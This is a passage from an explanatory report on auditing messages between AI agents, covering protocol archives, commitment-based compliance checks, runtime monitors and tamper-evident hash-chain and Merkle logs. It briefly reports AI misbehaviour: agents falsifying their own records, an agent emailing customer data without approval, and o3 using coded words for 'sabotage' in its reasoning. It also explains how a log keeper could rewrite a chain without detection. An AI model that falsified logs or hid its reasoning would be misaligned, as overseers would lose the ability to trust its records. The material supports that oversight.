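The log still needs a record of acceptance because a hash identifies a text without showing that it is sound. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, rate Agora as high-risk partly because fake or outdated protocol documents could spread from agent to agent. Agora requires receivers to check the hash, which stops a web host from swapping the text but can't show that the sender chose a sound document. Somebody can write a harmful "update" with a valid hash, and agents can keep accepting an old document after everyone else has abandoned it. Anbiaee and colleagues based their ratings on reading the specifications, and their one experiment was about MCP, so the ratings don't measure how often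 such things happen. They do suggest that an auditor should ask who introduced a document, as well as what it contained.

Agora also uses SHA-1, an ageing hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an archive should record a stronger hash, such as SHA-256, alongside it.

### Reading a message six months later

Suppose a customer of the tour service complains in March that nobody warned her about the rain on 27 September. The booking agent was supposed to notify customers if the forecast for their date included heavy rain. The log contains its request for London's weather on that date and the weather agent's reply: temperature 11, precipitation 12, condition "rainy".

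| Log entry | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Date: 2024-09-27 | Probably the day of the forecast, possibly the day of the request | The day of the forecast |
| Temperature: 11 | Probably Celsius, given London's climate | 11 °C |
| Precipitation: 12 | 12 millimetres of rain, or a 12% chance of rain | 12 millimetres |
| Condition: rainy | Rain, but the other options are unknown | One of four options, none of them "heavy rain" |

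The complaint depends on whether the precipitation figure means a 12% chance of rain, which would hardly justify a warning, or 12 millimetres, which might. The word "rainy" makes millimetres more likely, but a company can't settle a dispute by guessing at units. With the document, the auditor knows that the booking agent received a forecast of 12 millimetres and sent no warning.

To judge whether the agent should have sent one, the auditor needs the booking agent's instructions as well as the document. Heavy rain was defined only in those instructions, and the document doesn't distinguish 12 millimetres in an hour from 12 millimetres over a day.

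This message is partly readable without the document because the agents kept English field names. A more compact protocol might have sent only "11;12;3", which would be just as clear to a reader with the document but useless to anyone else. The archive therefore becomes more important as agents shorten their messages to save money.

If the archive has no copy but the log contains the hash, the auditor can ask other companies for a copy of the document. Suppose the firm that runs the weather agent sends a document. The firm has an interest in the outcome, but the auditor doesn't need to trust it, because if the document's hash matches the one in the log, it is the document that the message referred to.

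### When a document disappears

Agora lets agents store protocol documents wherever they like, and the addresses in a message may stop working long before anyone complains. The software around the agents can preserve each document by downloading it, checking its hash and archiving it before delivering the first message that uses it. The archive needs almost no storage, since the weather document is about a page long and a million messages can share one copy. Archiving delays the first message slightly.

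The harder decision is what to do if the download fails. Delivering the message anyway leaves a gap in the record, but holding it stops the work. In Agora, the receiver can instead reject the protocol, and the sender can repeat the request in natural language. At the prices in the weather demonstration, this would cost about two cents.

Companies could also share a registry of protocols. *AgentHub* (2025) presents a prototype registry of agents that stores each version of an agent's description permanently under its hash. It keeps information that changes, such as whether a version is still active, in separate records, and adds new events to an agent's history. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) also uses hash-based storage, along with digital signatures. Both list agents, not the protocols that agents negotiate, but *AgentHub*'s separation of fixed and changing information would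 suit protocols well. The text of a protocol document would never change, while its status could go from proposed to approved to withdrawn. An auditor could then check whether the weather protocol was approved on 27 September, even if its status has since changed.

A registry would also reduce duplication. In the 100-agent demonstration, agents in different parts of the network sometimes invented similar protocols independently. They could still communicate, because the receiver used whichever protocol the sender picked. But an auditor who wants every forecast for London would have to write a separate search for each version.

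But somebody has to run the registry and decide who may add to it. Chang and colleagues consider it an open question how to give agents an economic reason to upload what they have negotiated. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that to work together, systems need lasting processes for versioning, conformance and change control as well as message formats. Foundations and maintainers do that work for A2A and MCP, but nobody does it for a protocol that two agents invented unless their operators take it on. A company should therefore keep its own archive even if a shared registry exists.

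### When the code departs from the document

An archived document can mislead an auditor if the agents don't follow it. Suppose the weather agent's data supplier switches from millimetres to inches, and the routine copies the number without converting it. The reply for 27 September now gives the precipitation as 0.47. The auditor looks up the document, reads this as about half a millimetre, and concludes that the booking agent was right not to warn anyone. Without the document, the auditor might have wondered about the unit.

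Conformance tests can catch some of these errors. A tester sends requests with known answers to the routine and compares the replies with what the document specifies. The test data that two agents negotiate under the Agent Network Protocol would be a good start, if someone archives it and runs the tests again for every new version. But a test that checks only the format would accept 0.47, because the document specifies only a number, so the test has to include a day with known rainfall. The company also has to repeat the tests on a schedule, not just for new versions, because in this example the supplier changed and the routine did not. Someone has to keep the known answers up to date.

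Sampled replay uses real traffic instead. A program picks logged requests at random, has a language model answer them by following the document, and compares the answers with what the routine sent. The forecast will have changed by the time of the replay, so the company also has to store the original data from the weather database.

The number of messages to replay depends on how rare the errors are. If a routine gets a share q of its messages wrong, a random sample of n messages contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If one message in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including an error, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. At two cents per message, these samples would cost about 20 and 60 dollars. The sample doesn't have to grow with the traffic, so replay costs less per message sent in busy systems than in quiet ones. An error that affects every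 message, such as the switch to inches, would show up almost immediately.

If the two answers differ, the model may be the one that misread the document, so someone needs to look at each case that replay flags before calling it a fault.

### When an old field gets a new meaning

Agents can also keep a field and change what they mean by it. The weather protocol has no word for fog, so the weather agent might start reporting fog as "cloudy". The booking agent might notice that customers complain about tours on some "cloudy" days and start cancelling those tours. Every message would still match the document's format, but an auditor would wonder why the company cancelled tours because of clouds.

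This is less likely while routines handle both sides, because a routine treats a field the same way until someone replaces the routine. The risk is greater where language models write or read the messages. Schoenegger and colleagues cite evidence that even a single model can develop private meanings, such as OpenAI's o3 consistently using words like "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its recorded reasoning.

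*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two agents mean the same thing by a term. A tester shows both agents the same set of events, such as old weather reports, and asks whether the term applies to each. An agent can answer yes or no, or stay neutral. If the weather agent says a foggy morning is "cloudy" and the booking agent says it isn't, their answers contradict each other. A public ledger records every answer with an identifier for the event, so a third party can check the results.

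Let k be the number of events on which both agents gave a yes or no, and p the share of those on which they contradicted each other. A small sample can look better than it should, so Schoenegger and colleagues calculate an upper limit u for the true rate, using a standard formula known as the Wilson bound:

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. A term passes if u is at most some threshold, such as 5%, and the agents didn't stay neutral too often. When there are no contradictions, the formula simplifies to z²/(k + z²), so a term needs at least 52 comparisons to pass at 5%. With one contradiction, it needs at least 87. The bound is approximate. A term with a true contradiction rate of 5% would have no contradictions in 52 comparisons about 7% of the time.

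For decisions that matter, the agents then use only the terms that passed. Schoenegger and colleagues simulated this with two agents and six colour terms:

| Difference between the agents | Contradictions, all terms | Contradictions, passed terms only | Terms that passed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Moderate drift | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Unrelated meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

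The improvement comes with a loss of vocabulary. It was largest for agents that had almost no words left, and even agents with identical rules lost about a third of their terms because of noise. In a test with two versions of a small language model that sorted online content, contradictions fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, but only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. The terms that failed were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", and it's hard to see how a content moderation system could work without them.

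Terms also have to be retested, because a result is valid only while the agents stay the same. In another simulation, the researchers made one agent's meanings drift after the terms had passed, and contradictions rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting removed the term that had drifted and brought the rate back to about 2%, but the shared vocabulary shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Getting one agent to adopt the other's meaning raised the vocabulary to 4.0 terms.

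The method tests terms one at a time, so agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" and still disagree on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer the test honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues think current systems probably can't game the test, but they offer no experiment to support this.

A simpler remedy, which would prevent much of the problem with the weather protocol, is to include the value "other" in the document with a space for an explanation. The weather agent could then report fog accurately. If "other: fog" keeps turning up, the agents can write a new document with a new hash, and the log will show when the meaning changed. The drawback is that the company has to accept some free text that a program can't easily check.

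### Which protocols a person should review

Having a person approve every new protocol would quickly use up the savings. If a reviewer costs 60 dollars an hour and spends ten minutes on a protocol document, the review costs 10 dollars, the same as 500 natural-language exchanges in the weather demonstration. The protocol would then have to be used about 500 times to pay for itself, instead of three.

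Matching the review to the risk makes more sense. The Agent Network Protocol already does something similar for actions. Agents can look up public information on their own authority, but a person has to authorize payments and disclosures of private data. A company could divide protocols the same way. Automatic checks would be enough for a weather protocol, while a protocol for customer records would need a person's approval before its first use. The agents could keep working in natural language until the reviewer decides, so the delay would cost about two cents per exchange.

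The reviewer should judge a protocol by what its fields can hold, since its stated purpose may be misleading. The original weather protocol restricts the condition to four words, but its location field accepts any text. If the booking agent starts adding the customer's name and hotel to that field to get a more precise forecast, a protocol that was approved as harmless will carry personal data to another company. Limiting the field, for example to a list of cities, would prevent this, but the agents would need a new document the first time a customer books a tour somewhere else.

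## How can conduct be checked without prescribing the messages?

A protocol document lets an auditor read a message, but the auditor still has to judge whether the agents did what they should have. The auditor can use rules about what the agents owe each other, which last longer than rules about which messages they may send. For example, a seller that has taken a buyer's money owes the goods, whether the two agents made the deal in full sentences, on a form or in two-letter codes. If the auditor instead compared the log with a permitted sequence of messages, agents that keep revising their protocols would constantly break the rules, even while treating each other fairly.

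Most of the theory behind such rules is older than language models and came from a dispute over what a message between two programs means.

### Why meaning has to be public

In KQML, an agent reports rain by sending the content "raining" with the label "tell". KQML's designers explained such labels informally, and projects developed dialects that other projects' agents couldn't understand. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, hoped that exact definitions would prevent this in its own language, FIPA-ACL. It took most of these definitions from a France Télécom language that defines messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. In that language, an agent may inform another that it is raining only if the sender believes this and can establish that the other agent doesn't.

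Suppose a selling agent tells a buying agent that an item is in stock when it isn't. Under a definition of this kind, the seller broke the rules only if it knew the item was out of stock. The log shows what the seller said but not what it believed. An auditor could ask for the seller's program, but the vendor may treat it as a trade secret, and most programs have no list of beliefs to look up. If the seller is a language model, its written reasoning doesn't establish what it believed either.

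In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that a standard is useless if nobody can determine which party failed to comply with it. Compliance is testable only if messages have a public meaning, which any observer can work out from shared conventions. In an auction, for example, a winning bidder owes the price even if she never intended to pay. Singh also pointed out that defining messages by what agents believe rules out useful ones, such as a seller closing a negotiation with "so the price is $5" when the buyer already believes that. The older agent languages also had labels for informing and requesting but none for promising, even though business depends on promises.

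Judging messages by their public meaning treats a lie and an honest mistake as the same breach. That is acceptable for deciding who owes whom compensation, but less helpful to the engineer who has to repair the agent.

### Commitments

Singh and his colleagues proposed commitments as the public meaning. A commitment is an obligation of one agent (the debtor) to another (the creditor). In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Yolum and Singh (2002) write C(x, y, p) for an unconditional commitment by debtor x to creditor y to bring about p. They write CC(x, y, p, q) for a conditional commitment, in which x commits to bringing about q if condition p is met. For example, a seller that quotes a price of $40 commits to delivering the goods if the buyer agrees to pay that amount.

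Messages and other events change commitments in a small number of ways:

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins | The seller quotes a price |
| Detach | Whoever meets the condition | A conditional commitment becomes unconditional | The buyer accepts, so the seller owes the goods |
| Discharge | Debtor | The debtor keeps the commitment | The seller delivers |
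| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws | The seller has run out of stock |
| Release | Creditor | The creditor lets the debtor off | The buyer no longer wants the goods |
| Delegate | Debtor | Another agent becomes the debtor | The buyer asks its bank to pay |
| Assign | Creditor | Another agent becomes the creditor | The seller directs the payment to its parent company |

Yolum and Singh treat detaching as an automatic consequence of the condition coming true, and the other six as operations. If the promised result comes about before the condition is met, the conditional commitment ends and nobody owes anything under it.

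An agent that could cancel its commitments freely would never break one. Venkatraman and Singh's *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* restricts cancellation with metacommitments, which are commitments about other commitments. These determine who may cancel, release or delegate a commitment, and what the agent owes instead. For example, a protocol might let a seller cancel an order only if the seller also commits to a refund. The paper's definition of a protocol includes little more than a set of metacommitments for each role and a list of which message performs which operation.

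In both papers, delegating a commitment releases the original debtor, so a buyer that delegates a payment to its bank owes nothing more, even if the bank never pays. Venkatraman and Singh require the original debtor to inform the creditor, but their message pattern doesn't include the creditor's consent. An agent could therefore shed its debts by passing them to an agent with no money. To hold its partners to account, a company should add a metacommitment that makes the original debtor liable if the new one fails.

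Yolum and Singh also treat a prohibition as a commitment not to do something, such as a merchant's commitment not to send advertisements to a client who has forbidden them. In the email case, every agent that joined the task could take on a commitment to the operator not to send customer data to outsiders without approval. Agent B would then have broken its commitment by sending the email, regardless of how the two agents had worded their messages.

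### One purchase in three orders

Yolum and Singh use NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods on the internet. In its standard sequence, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, and the merchant delivers the goods in encrypted form. The customer then pays, and the merchant sends a receipt containing the decryption key.

Customers and merchants have good reasons to depart from this sequence. A merchant may send an unrequested quote as an advertisement, or deliver software before anyone has ordered it, as with a free trial. A customer in a hurry may accept before hearing the price. A checker that accepts only the standard sequence would report all of these as errors.

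With commitments, three promises are enough. The quote commits the seller to deliver the goods if the buyer accepts, and to send a receipt if the buyer pays. The acceptance commits the buyer to pay if the goods arrive. It also meets the condition of the seller's first promise, so the seller now owes the goods. Suppose the agents have agreed to finish everything by noon on Friday, and the log of four purchases shows the following messages after the acceptance:

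| Logged messages | After acceptance | After the first message | After the second | At noon on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods, payment, receipt | Seller owes goods | Buyer owes payment | Seller owes receipt | Nobody owes anything |
| Payment, receipt, goods | Seller owes goods | Seller owes goods and receipt | Seller owes goods | Nobody owes anything |
| Goods, receipt, payment | Seller owes goods | Buyer owes payment | Buyer owes payment | Nobody owes anything |
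| Goods, payment | Seller owes goods | Buyer owes payment | Seller owes receipt | Seller owes receipt |

In the purchase that starts with the payment, the buyer keeps its promise to pay before the condition on that promise is met, so the promise ends. The payment also meets the condition for the receipt, so the seller now owes both the receipt and the goods. It sends them in that order, and then neither side owes anything. In the purchase where the receipt comes before the payment, the seller trusts a regular customer with the key. This ends the seller's promise of a receipt, but the buyer still has to pay, and does.

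Only the purchase with no receipt breaks a promise. Its messages all follow the standard NetBill sequence, so a person skimming the log would probably find it more normal than the two unusual purchases that comply. The auditor can also see that the seller is at fault, because the seller is the debtor of the open commitment.

Goods, payment and receipt can arrive in six orders, and all six satisfy the three promises. Under the stricter rules that Yolum and Singh give for NetBill, a payment counts only after the goods have arrived, and a receipt only after the payment. They note that a designer can allow more kinds of run by dropping such preconditions, and this example drops both.

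Commitments also cover the case where the seller delivers software that nobody ordered. The buyer hasn't accepted anything and so has no commitment to pay. But under Yolum and Singh's rules, the delivery commits the seller to sending a receipt if the buyer pays anyway.

### Information protocols

Some rules about the order of actions are useful. A bank can't transfer money before it knows the amount and the account, and a company may require approval before an email goes out. *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Singh, 2011) presents BSPL, a protocol language that can express such rules without listing any sequence of messages. A BSPL protocol specifies what information the sender of each message must already have and what information the message itself supplies. Protocols written this way are called information protocols.

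Chopra and Singh (2020), in *Programming for Autonomy*, give a complete protocol for a purchase:

| Message | Sender | Must already know | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a quote | Buyer | Nothing | Order number, item, address |
| Quote | Seller | Order number, item | Price |
| Payment | Buyer | Order number, item | Amount |
| Delivery | Seller | Order number, item, address | Status |

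The request has to come first because every other message needs the order number. After that, the quote, the payment and the delivery can come in any order. The buyer can pay before seeing a quote, because a payment doesn't require the price. A designer can prevent this by requiring the buyer to know the price before paying. Requiring the seller to know the amount paid before delivering would make payment in advance compulsory. Singh compares this kind of choice to restaurants, where customers pay first for fast food and last for a traditional meal.

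An agent can send a message only if it knows every item in the "must already know" column and doesn't yet know the items that the message supplies. Each item gets one permanent value per order number. This lets a designer rule out contradictory messages by having them supply the same item. If "accept" and "reject" both supply "decision", the buyer can send only one of them for each order. This method is safe only when the same party controls both messages, since two agents might otherwise supply the same item at the same moment. Singh has no general solution for that case, but a designer can check a protocol for it in advance.

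To check a log, an auditor searches the sender's earlier messages, both sent and received, for the values each message needed. The auditor needs only the order of each agent's own messages, not a common clock. For approvals, the company would require an agent to know an approval number before it sends customer data, and let only a person's approval supply one. An email containing customer data would then break the rule if it had no number, or had a number that the agent never received. Agents A and B could word everything else as they liked.

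Two things will restrict agents that adapt. The values can't change, so a buyer who moves house halfway through an order has to start a new order, unless the designer provided a separate item for a new address. Someone also has to define the items. Agents that write their own protocol documents, as in Agora, could include a table like the one above, which is short and easy for a program to check. But they could also leave out the approval number, so the company would have to require it in every protocol that carries customer data.

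Information protocols also don't check whether the buyer paid the quoted price. Singh leaves such checks to commitments, and BSPL has an optional clause for stating what a message means. In his example, issuing a policy commits the insurer to handling the subscriber's claims. One policy can lead to any number of claims, each with its own identifier.

The insurance example also shows a weakness in Yolum and Singh's test for whether a run is finished. They call a run complete if nobody has an unconditional commitment left to keep. Singh objects that a run that never started would pass this test, while a negotiation whose purpose is a binding contract would fail it. An auditor does better to check whether any commitment is overdue, which is why the purchases above needed a deadline.

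Developers can build on existing software to use these ideas. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) presents software for writing agents around flexible protocols, with each agent carrying out the interactions of its role.

### Checking a trace as it grows

An auditor can start checking while the agents are still running. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor reads a trace event by event and checks it against a formal rule. The rule for receipts might be G(paid → F receipt), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". This rule requires that whenever the buyer has paid, a receipt follows at some point.

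A log of a purchase still in progress can't show that this rule was broken, because the receipt might arrive later. If the rule sets a 24-hour deadline, the monitor can check each payment against it. The seller has complied if the receipt arrived in time and is in breach if 24 hours passed without one. Otherwise the result is still open, and the monitor only has to wait, unlike when missing fields make a result undecidable. Breaches of a ban can be detected sooner. For example, the rule against sending customer data without approval is broken as soon as an agent sends the email.

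Venkatraman and Singh applied this approach to commitments. Software engineers often check a program's design against a formal rule before anyone uses it, but an agent's vendor may refuse to disclose the design. Checking messages as they occur doesn't require the design, though it supports a weaker conclusion. It can prove that an agent broke a commitment, but not that the agent always follows the protocol, because even after a thousand clean purchases it may behave differently in the next one.

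Any participant can run the check, not just a central authority. Venkatraman and Singh designed the messages for each operation so that a creditor always sees when a commitment is created and when it ends. For example, a seller that assigns a payment to its parent company must inform both the parent company and the buyer. A company can therefore check in its own log whether other agents have kept their promises to it. The monitor can discard a commitment once it has ended, so its workload depends on how many are open, but the audit trail still has to keep them all.

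A creditor can't always see whether the debtor had a valid excuse. Venkatraman and Singh illustrate this with a fish market, where an auctioneer announces a price and each bidder answers yes or no, with silence counting as no. The auctioneer commits to selling at that price if exactly one bidder says yes, and raises the price if several do. Suppose a bidder says yes and gets no fish. If she can't hear the others, she doesn't know whether someone else also said yes, in which case the auctioneer owes her nothing. The bidders can settle this by pooling what they observed. In a traditional market, where everyone shouts, any bystander could settle it alone.

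In many exchanges between agents, an agent can't see the messages that the other parties send each other. Agent B can tell agent A that another customer has taken the last item, and agent A's log won't show whether this is true. A company that relies on partners' agents may want the right to see the messages behind such a claim, and it needs to agree on this with its partners before a dispute arises.

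Venkatraman and Singh assume that messages arrive reliably and that agents don't forge timestamps. They leave for later work the problem of agents that fake messages or deny receiving them. An agent that finds a breach can remind the debtor, warn other agents, or report it to whoever runs the system, who may ask for certified logs before imposing a penalty.

### Turning free language into commitments

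The main objection to this approach is that someone has to determine which commitment a message creates. Venkatraman and Singh, Yolum and Singh, and Singh all start from messages whose effects a designer has already declared. In the fish market, for example, "yes" is a bid because the protocol defines it as one. So we can't tell from their proofs and examples how often a program would misread the messages of two language models bargaining in ordinary sentences.

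Suppose a selling agent writes, "We should be able to get it to you by Friday." The buyer might take this as a promise when the seller meant it as a forecast. If the buyer replies "Fine, go ahead" after the seller has made two offers, it isn't clear which one the buyer accepted. A monitor that misreads such messages could miss a broken promise or flag an agent for breaking a promise it never made.

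Even a small error rate can make most of a monitor's reports wrong. Suppose a language model assigns each message to the right operation 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and a purchase has five messages. It will misclassify at least one message in about 10% of purchases, because 0.98⁵ is roughly 0.90. If one purchase in 200 involves a real breach, 10,000 purchases will include 50 with a breach and about 960 with a misclassified message. Even if only half of those 960 lead to a false accusation, around nine in ten of the monitor's reports will be wrong. These figures are hypothetical, but a company can measure its model's error rate by having people label a sample of messages and comparing the two sets of labels.

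Two people should label each message independently. If they disagree, for example about whether "should be able to" is a promise, the message has no single right reading, and a better model wouldn't settle it. The monitor should then report the commitment as disputed.

Companies can reduce the number of messages that need interpretation. The monitor can get payment records from the payment system and delivery records from the delivery service. A receipt can have a fixed format without limiting what the agents discuss. In the purchase above, only the quote and the acceptance would then be in free language. At the same accuracy, the model would misread at least one of them in about 4% of purchases. That rate is still too high for automatic penalties, but it might be tolerable if a person reviews every accusation.

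Confirmation would handle most of the rest. The agents could negotiate however they liked, and before a deal took effect, the software around them would show both agents a short structured statement, such as "the seller owes the buyer 20 licences by noon on Friday if the buyer agrees to pay $40". If both confirm it, the log contains the commitment, and nobody has to infer it from the conversation. Each deal then needs an extra exchange, and an agent can still confirm a statement it has misread, but it can't easily claim afterwards that it made no promise.

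The common protocols mostly leave this step to whoever builds the system. Yuan and colleagues warn that this creates hidden work in maintaining systems and connecting different ones. Two companies that each write their own mapping could find different commitments in the same conversation. They would do better to agree on one mapping, or at least on the form of the confirmation, before their agents start trading.

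The protocol document is the natural place for the mapping when agents invent their own codes. If agents A and B agree that "7K" means "I accept your latest offer", the document should also state that the message commits its sender to pay on delivery, much as BSPL's optional clause does. An auditor can then apply the version of the mapping in force when a message was sent. The document should also state how silence affects a commitment, because no message is sent when an unanswered offer lapses.

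## How can an auditor tell whether a record has been altered?

An auditor can hold a seller to its promise only if the log accurately records that promise. In the email case, the company that keeps the log could avoid a lot of trouble by changing one line. Intruders have a similar motive, and *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) describes forged log files as the usual result of a break-in. Agents that can write to their own logs are a third risk, and some falsified records in July 2026.

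Nobody can reliably stop the owner of a disk from changing what is on it, so the realistic aim is tamper evidence, which means that an auditor will notice the change. Nian and colleagues use a four-level scale for this: no protection, append-only storage, a hash chain and signatures. Only two of the approaches to agent auditing they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

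### From append-only storage to signatures

Append-only storage accepts new entries and refuses to change or delete old ones. This prevents accidental changes and stops an agent that has only ordinary access from altering the record. But an administrator can turn the setting off, or copy everything except one entry into a new log, and the result looks just like an unaltered log. Companies can also buy "write only" storage devices, but Crosby and Wallach (2009) point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that security then depends on the device working as it should. They wanted a log whose keeper has to prove that it is behaving correctly.

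A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the earlier ones. If Xᵢ is the i-th event and H is the hash function, the hash of entry i is

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The function works on the stored bytes, so agents can change their format or protocol as often as they like without affecting the chain. The log does have to keep the exact bytes, because even reordering the fields of a message would change its hash.

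Suppose someone edits entry 3 of the log below so that agent B appears to have asked only for a name and address. This would shift the blame from agent B to the skill. (The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.)

| Entry | Event as first written | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator asks agent A to write to the customer | 4f1c | 4f1c |
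| 2 | Agent A hands the task to agent B | a07e | a07e |
| 3 | Agent B asks the skill for the customer's full record | 93b2 | 1c9f |
| 4 | The skill returns a name, an address and a payment history | 5d68 | 70d5 |
| 5 | Agent B sends the email | e81a | b344 |

If the editor changes only the event, the auditor's calculation gives 1c9f where the log has 93b2. Replacing that hash as well moves the mismatch to entry 4. To remove every mismatch, the editor has to replace the last three hashes, which takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret. The log is then consistent, but it ends in b344 instead of e81a. An auditor can notice this only if somebody else wrote down e81a.

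Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the editor deletes entries 4 and 5, the other three keep their original hashes and pass every check, and the work seems to have stopped before any data came back. The auditor again needs an outside copy of the latest hash, preferably with the number of entries, so the company should keep sending the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as an outside auditor or a business partner. The company can still rewrite whatever it has logged since the last hash it sent. With hourly hashes, that could be thousands of messages, but a hash is only 32 bytes, so sending one every minute takes very little data.

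A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the company signs its latest hash, an intruder without the key can't produce a convincing replacement, and the company can't deny having issued the hash. But the company can still rewrite the log and sign it again, so the top level of Nian and colleagues' scale offers little protection against a company that holds both the log and the only key. If the software around each agent signs that agent's messages with a separate key that the keeper of the log doesn't have, the keeper can still delete messages but can't invent them.

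### A hash chain for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail with three layers. In the capture layer, software reports events such as the start of a training run or a change of settings, and people enter approvals, waivers and attestations. The store layer keeps these events in an append-only, tamper-evident trail. In the use layer, auditors verify the trail, filter it by model or deployment, and export the parts they need.

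Ojewale and colleagues implemented part of this as a small open-source Python library. It connects to a popular training toolkit and to software that serves models over the web, and it includes a command-line tool for recording human decisions. The library writes all events to one text file as a SHA-256 hash chain, and a checking function recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. The architecture includes optional signatures, but the library's store uses only the hash chain.

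In the library that Ojewale and colleagues describe, anyone who can write to the file that holds the trail can shorten it or recalculate its chain from the start. Replaying the chain therefore can't confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, although they write that it does. Their architecture mentions anchoring such files to an outside timestamping or transparency service, which would solve the problem, but they don't describe this step for the library.

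The trail also records the lifecycle of a model rather than what an agent does during a run. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could use the trail to find out which version of the assistant was in use, how the bank had configured it and who had approved it, but not what one agent asked another to do. The closest feature in the library logs an event for each request to the model and each response, with hashes of the text, the response time and an optional short preview.

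A company could connect the two kinds of record by adding Ojewale and colleagues' deployment identifier to the envelope of every message. An auditor who finds a bad message from agent B could then look up who approved the version of agent B that sent it.

### Proving one entry among a million

To show that one message belongs to a hash chain with a given latest hash, the log's keeper has to supply every later entry too. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million events, this takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. Their own design produces a proof of about 3 kilobytes.

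It uses a Merkle tree, in which hashes are combined in pairs. For the five-entry log, the keeper builds one as follows:

1. Hash each entry separately to get h1, h2, h3, h4 and h5.
2. Hash h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34.
3. Hash h12 and h34 together to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 and h5 together to get the root, which depends on every entry.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper gives the auditor the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of h4, h12 and h5. The auditor hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, then with h12 to get h1234, and finally with h5 to get the root. If the result matches the root the company published earlier, entry 3 is unchanged. To cheat, the keeper would have to find a different entry with the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

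Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold, so the proof's length grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, as Cox explains in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019). Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A proof for a log of a billion entries would need about 30 hashes.

The auditor sees entry 3 but only hashes of the rest, so a company can show a customer the message about her without revealing anyone else's. Hashes give less privacy when agents have shortened their messages to codes. If an entry can only be one of a few hundred codes, a reader can hash them all and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

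A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. The keeper now sends h5, and the auditor hashes h1234 and h5 together. If this gives the current root, the first four entries are still the same. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach also found a way to prove that search results are complete. Suppose the software flags every message that contains customer data. The keeper marks each point in the tree that has a flagged message below it, and includes these marks in the hashes. When an auditor asks for all flagged messages, the keeper can leave out whole branches but has to show that they have no mark. This is useful in a dispute, where a company might otherwise hand over only some of the relevant messages. But a message that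 the software failed to flag won't appear in the results.

The hashing is also fast. Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core in 2009, or about 150 million a day, and 10,500 per second when it left the signing to other hardware. Someone still has to check the roots, though. If the keeper knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can change the entries behind that root with no risk. Auditors don't have to check every root, but the keeper must not be able to predict which ones they will skip.

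### Certificate transparency

The web already uses this kind of log. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked might issue a certificate for the bank's address to an impostor. Certificate Transparency, which Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) dates to 2013, records certificates in public logs so that wrongly issued ones can be detected.

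In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), an authority submits a certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp as a receipt. The log's tree is essentially Crosby and Wallach's. The bank, or anyone else, can watch the log for certificates that the bank never requested. The log doesn't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but the bank can find out and have it revoked.

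Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers can reject those without a log's timestamp. Companies could similarly have the software around agent B refuse any message without a receipt from the log. Agent A would then have to log its messages for agent B to receive them. The delay would be short if the log can issue a receipt before adding the entry to its tree, as in Certificate Transparency. A receipt for a message that never appears in the log is evidence that the log is faulty. In newer logs, according to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, clients check the inclusion proof instead of a timestamp.

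Certificate Transparency has also had failures that would matter for logs of agent communication. In June 2021, one bit changed in a hash in a log of more than 65 million entries, and several observers noticed. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explains that nobody could repair the log, because that would have meant finding data to match the damaged hash. Google had to retire the log, although there was no evidence that the operator had done anything wrong. The check can detect a one-bit change, but it can't distinguish fraud from a hardware fault. A company should keep a second copy of its log, so that an auditor who finds a mismatch can compare the two before accusing anyone.

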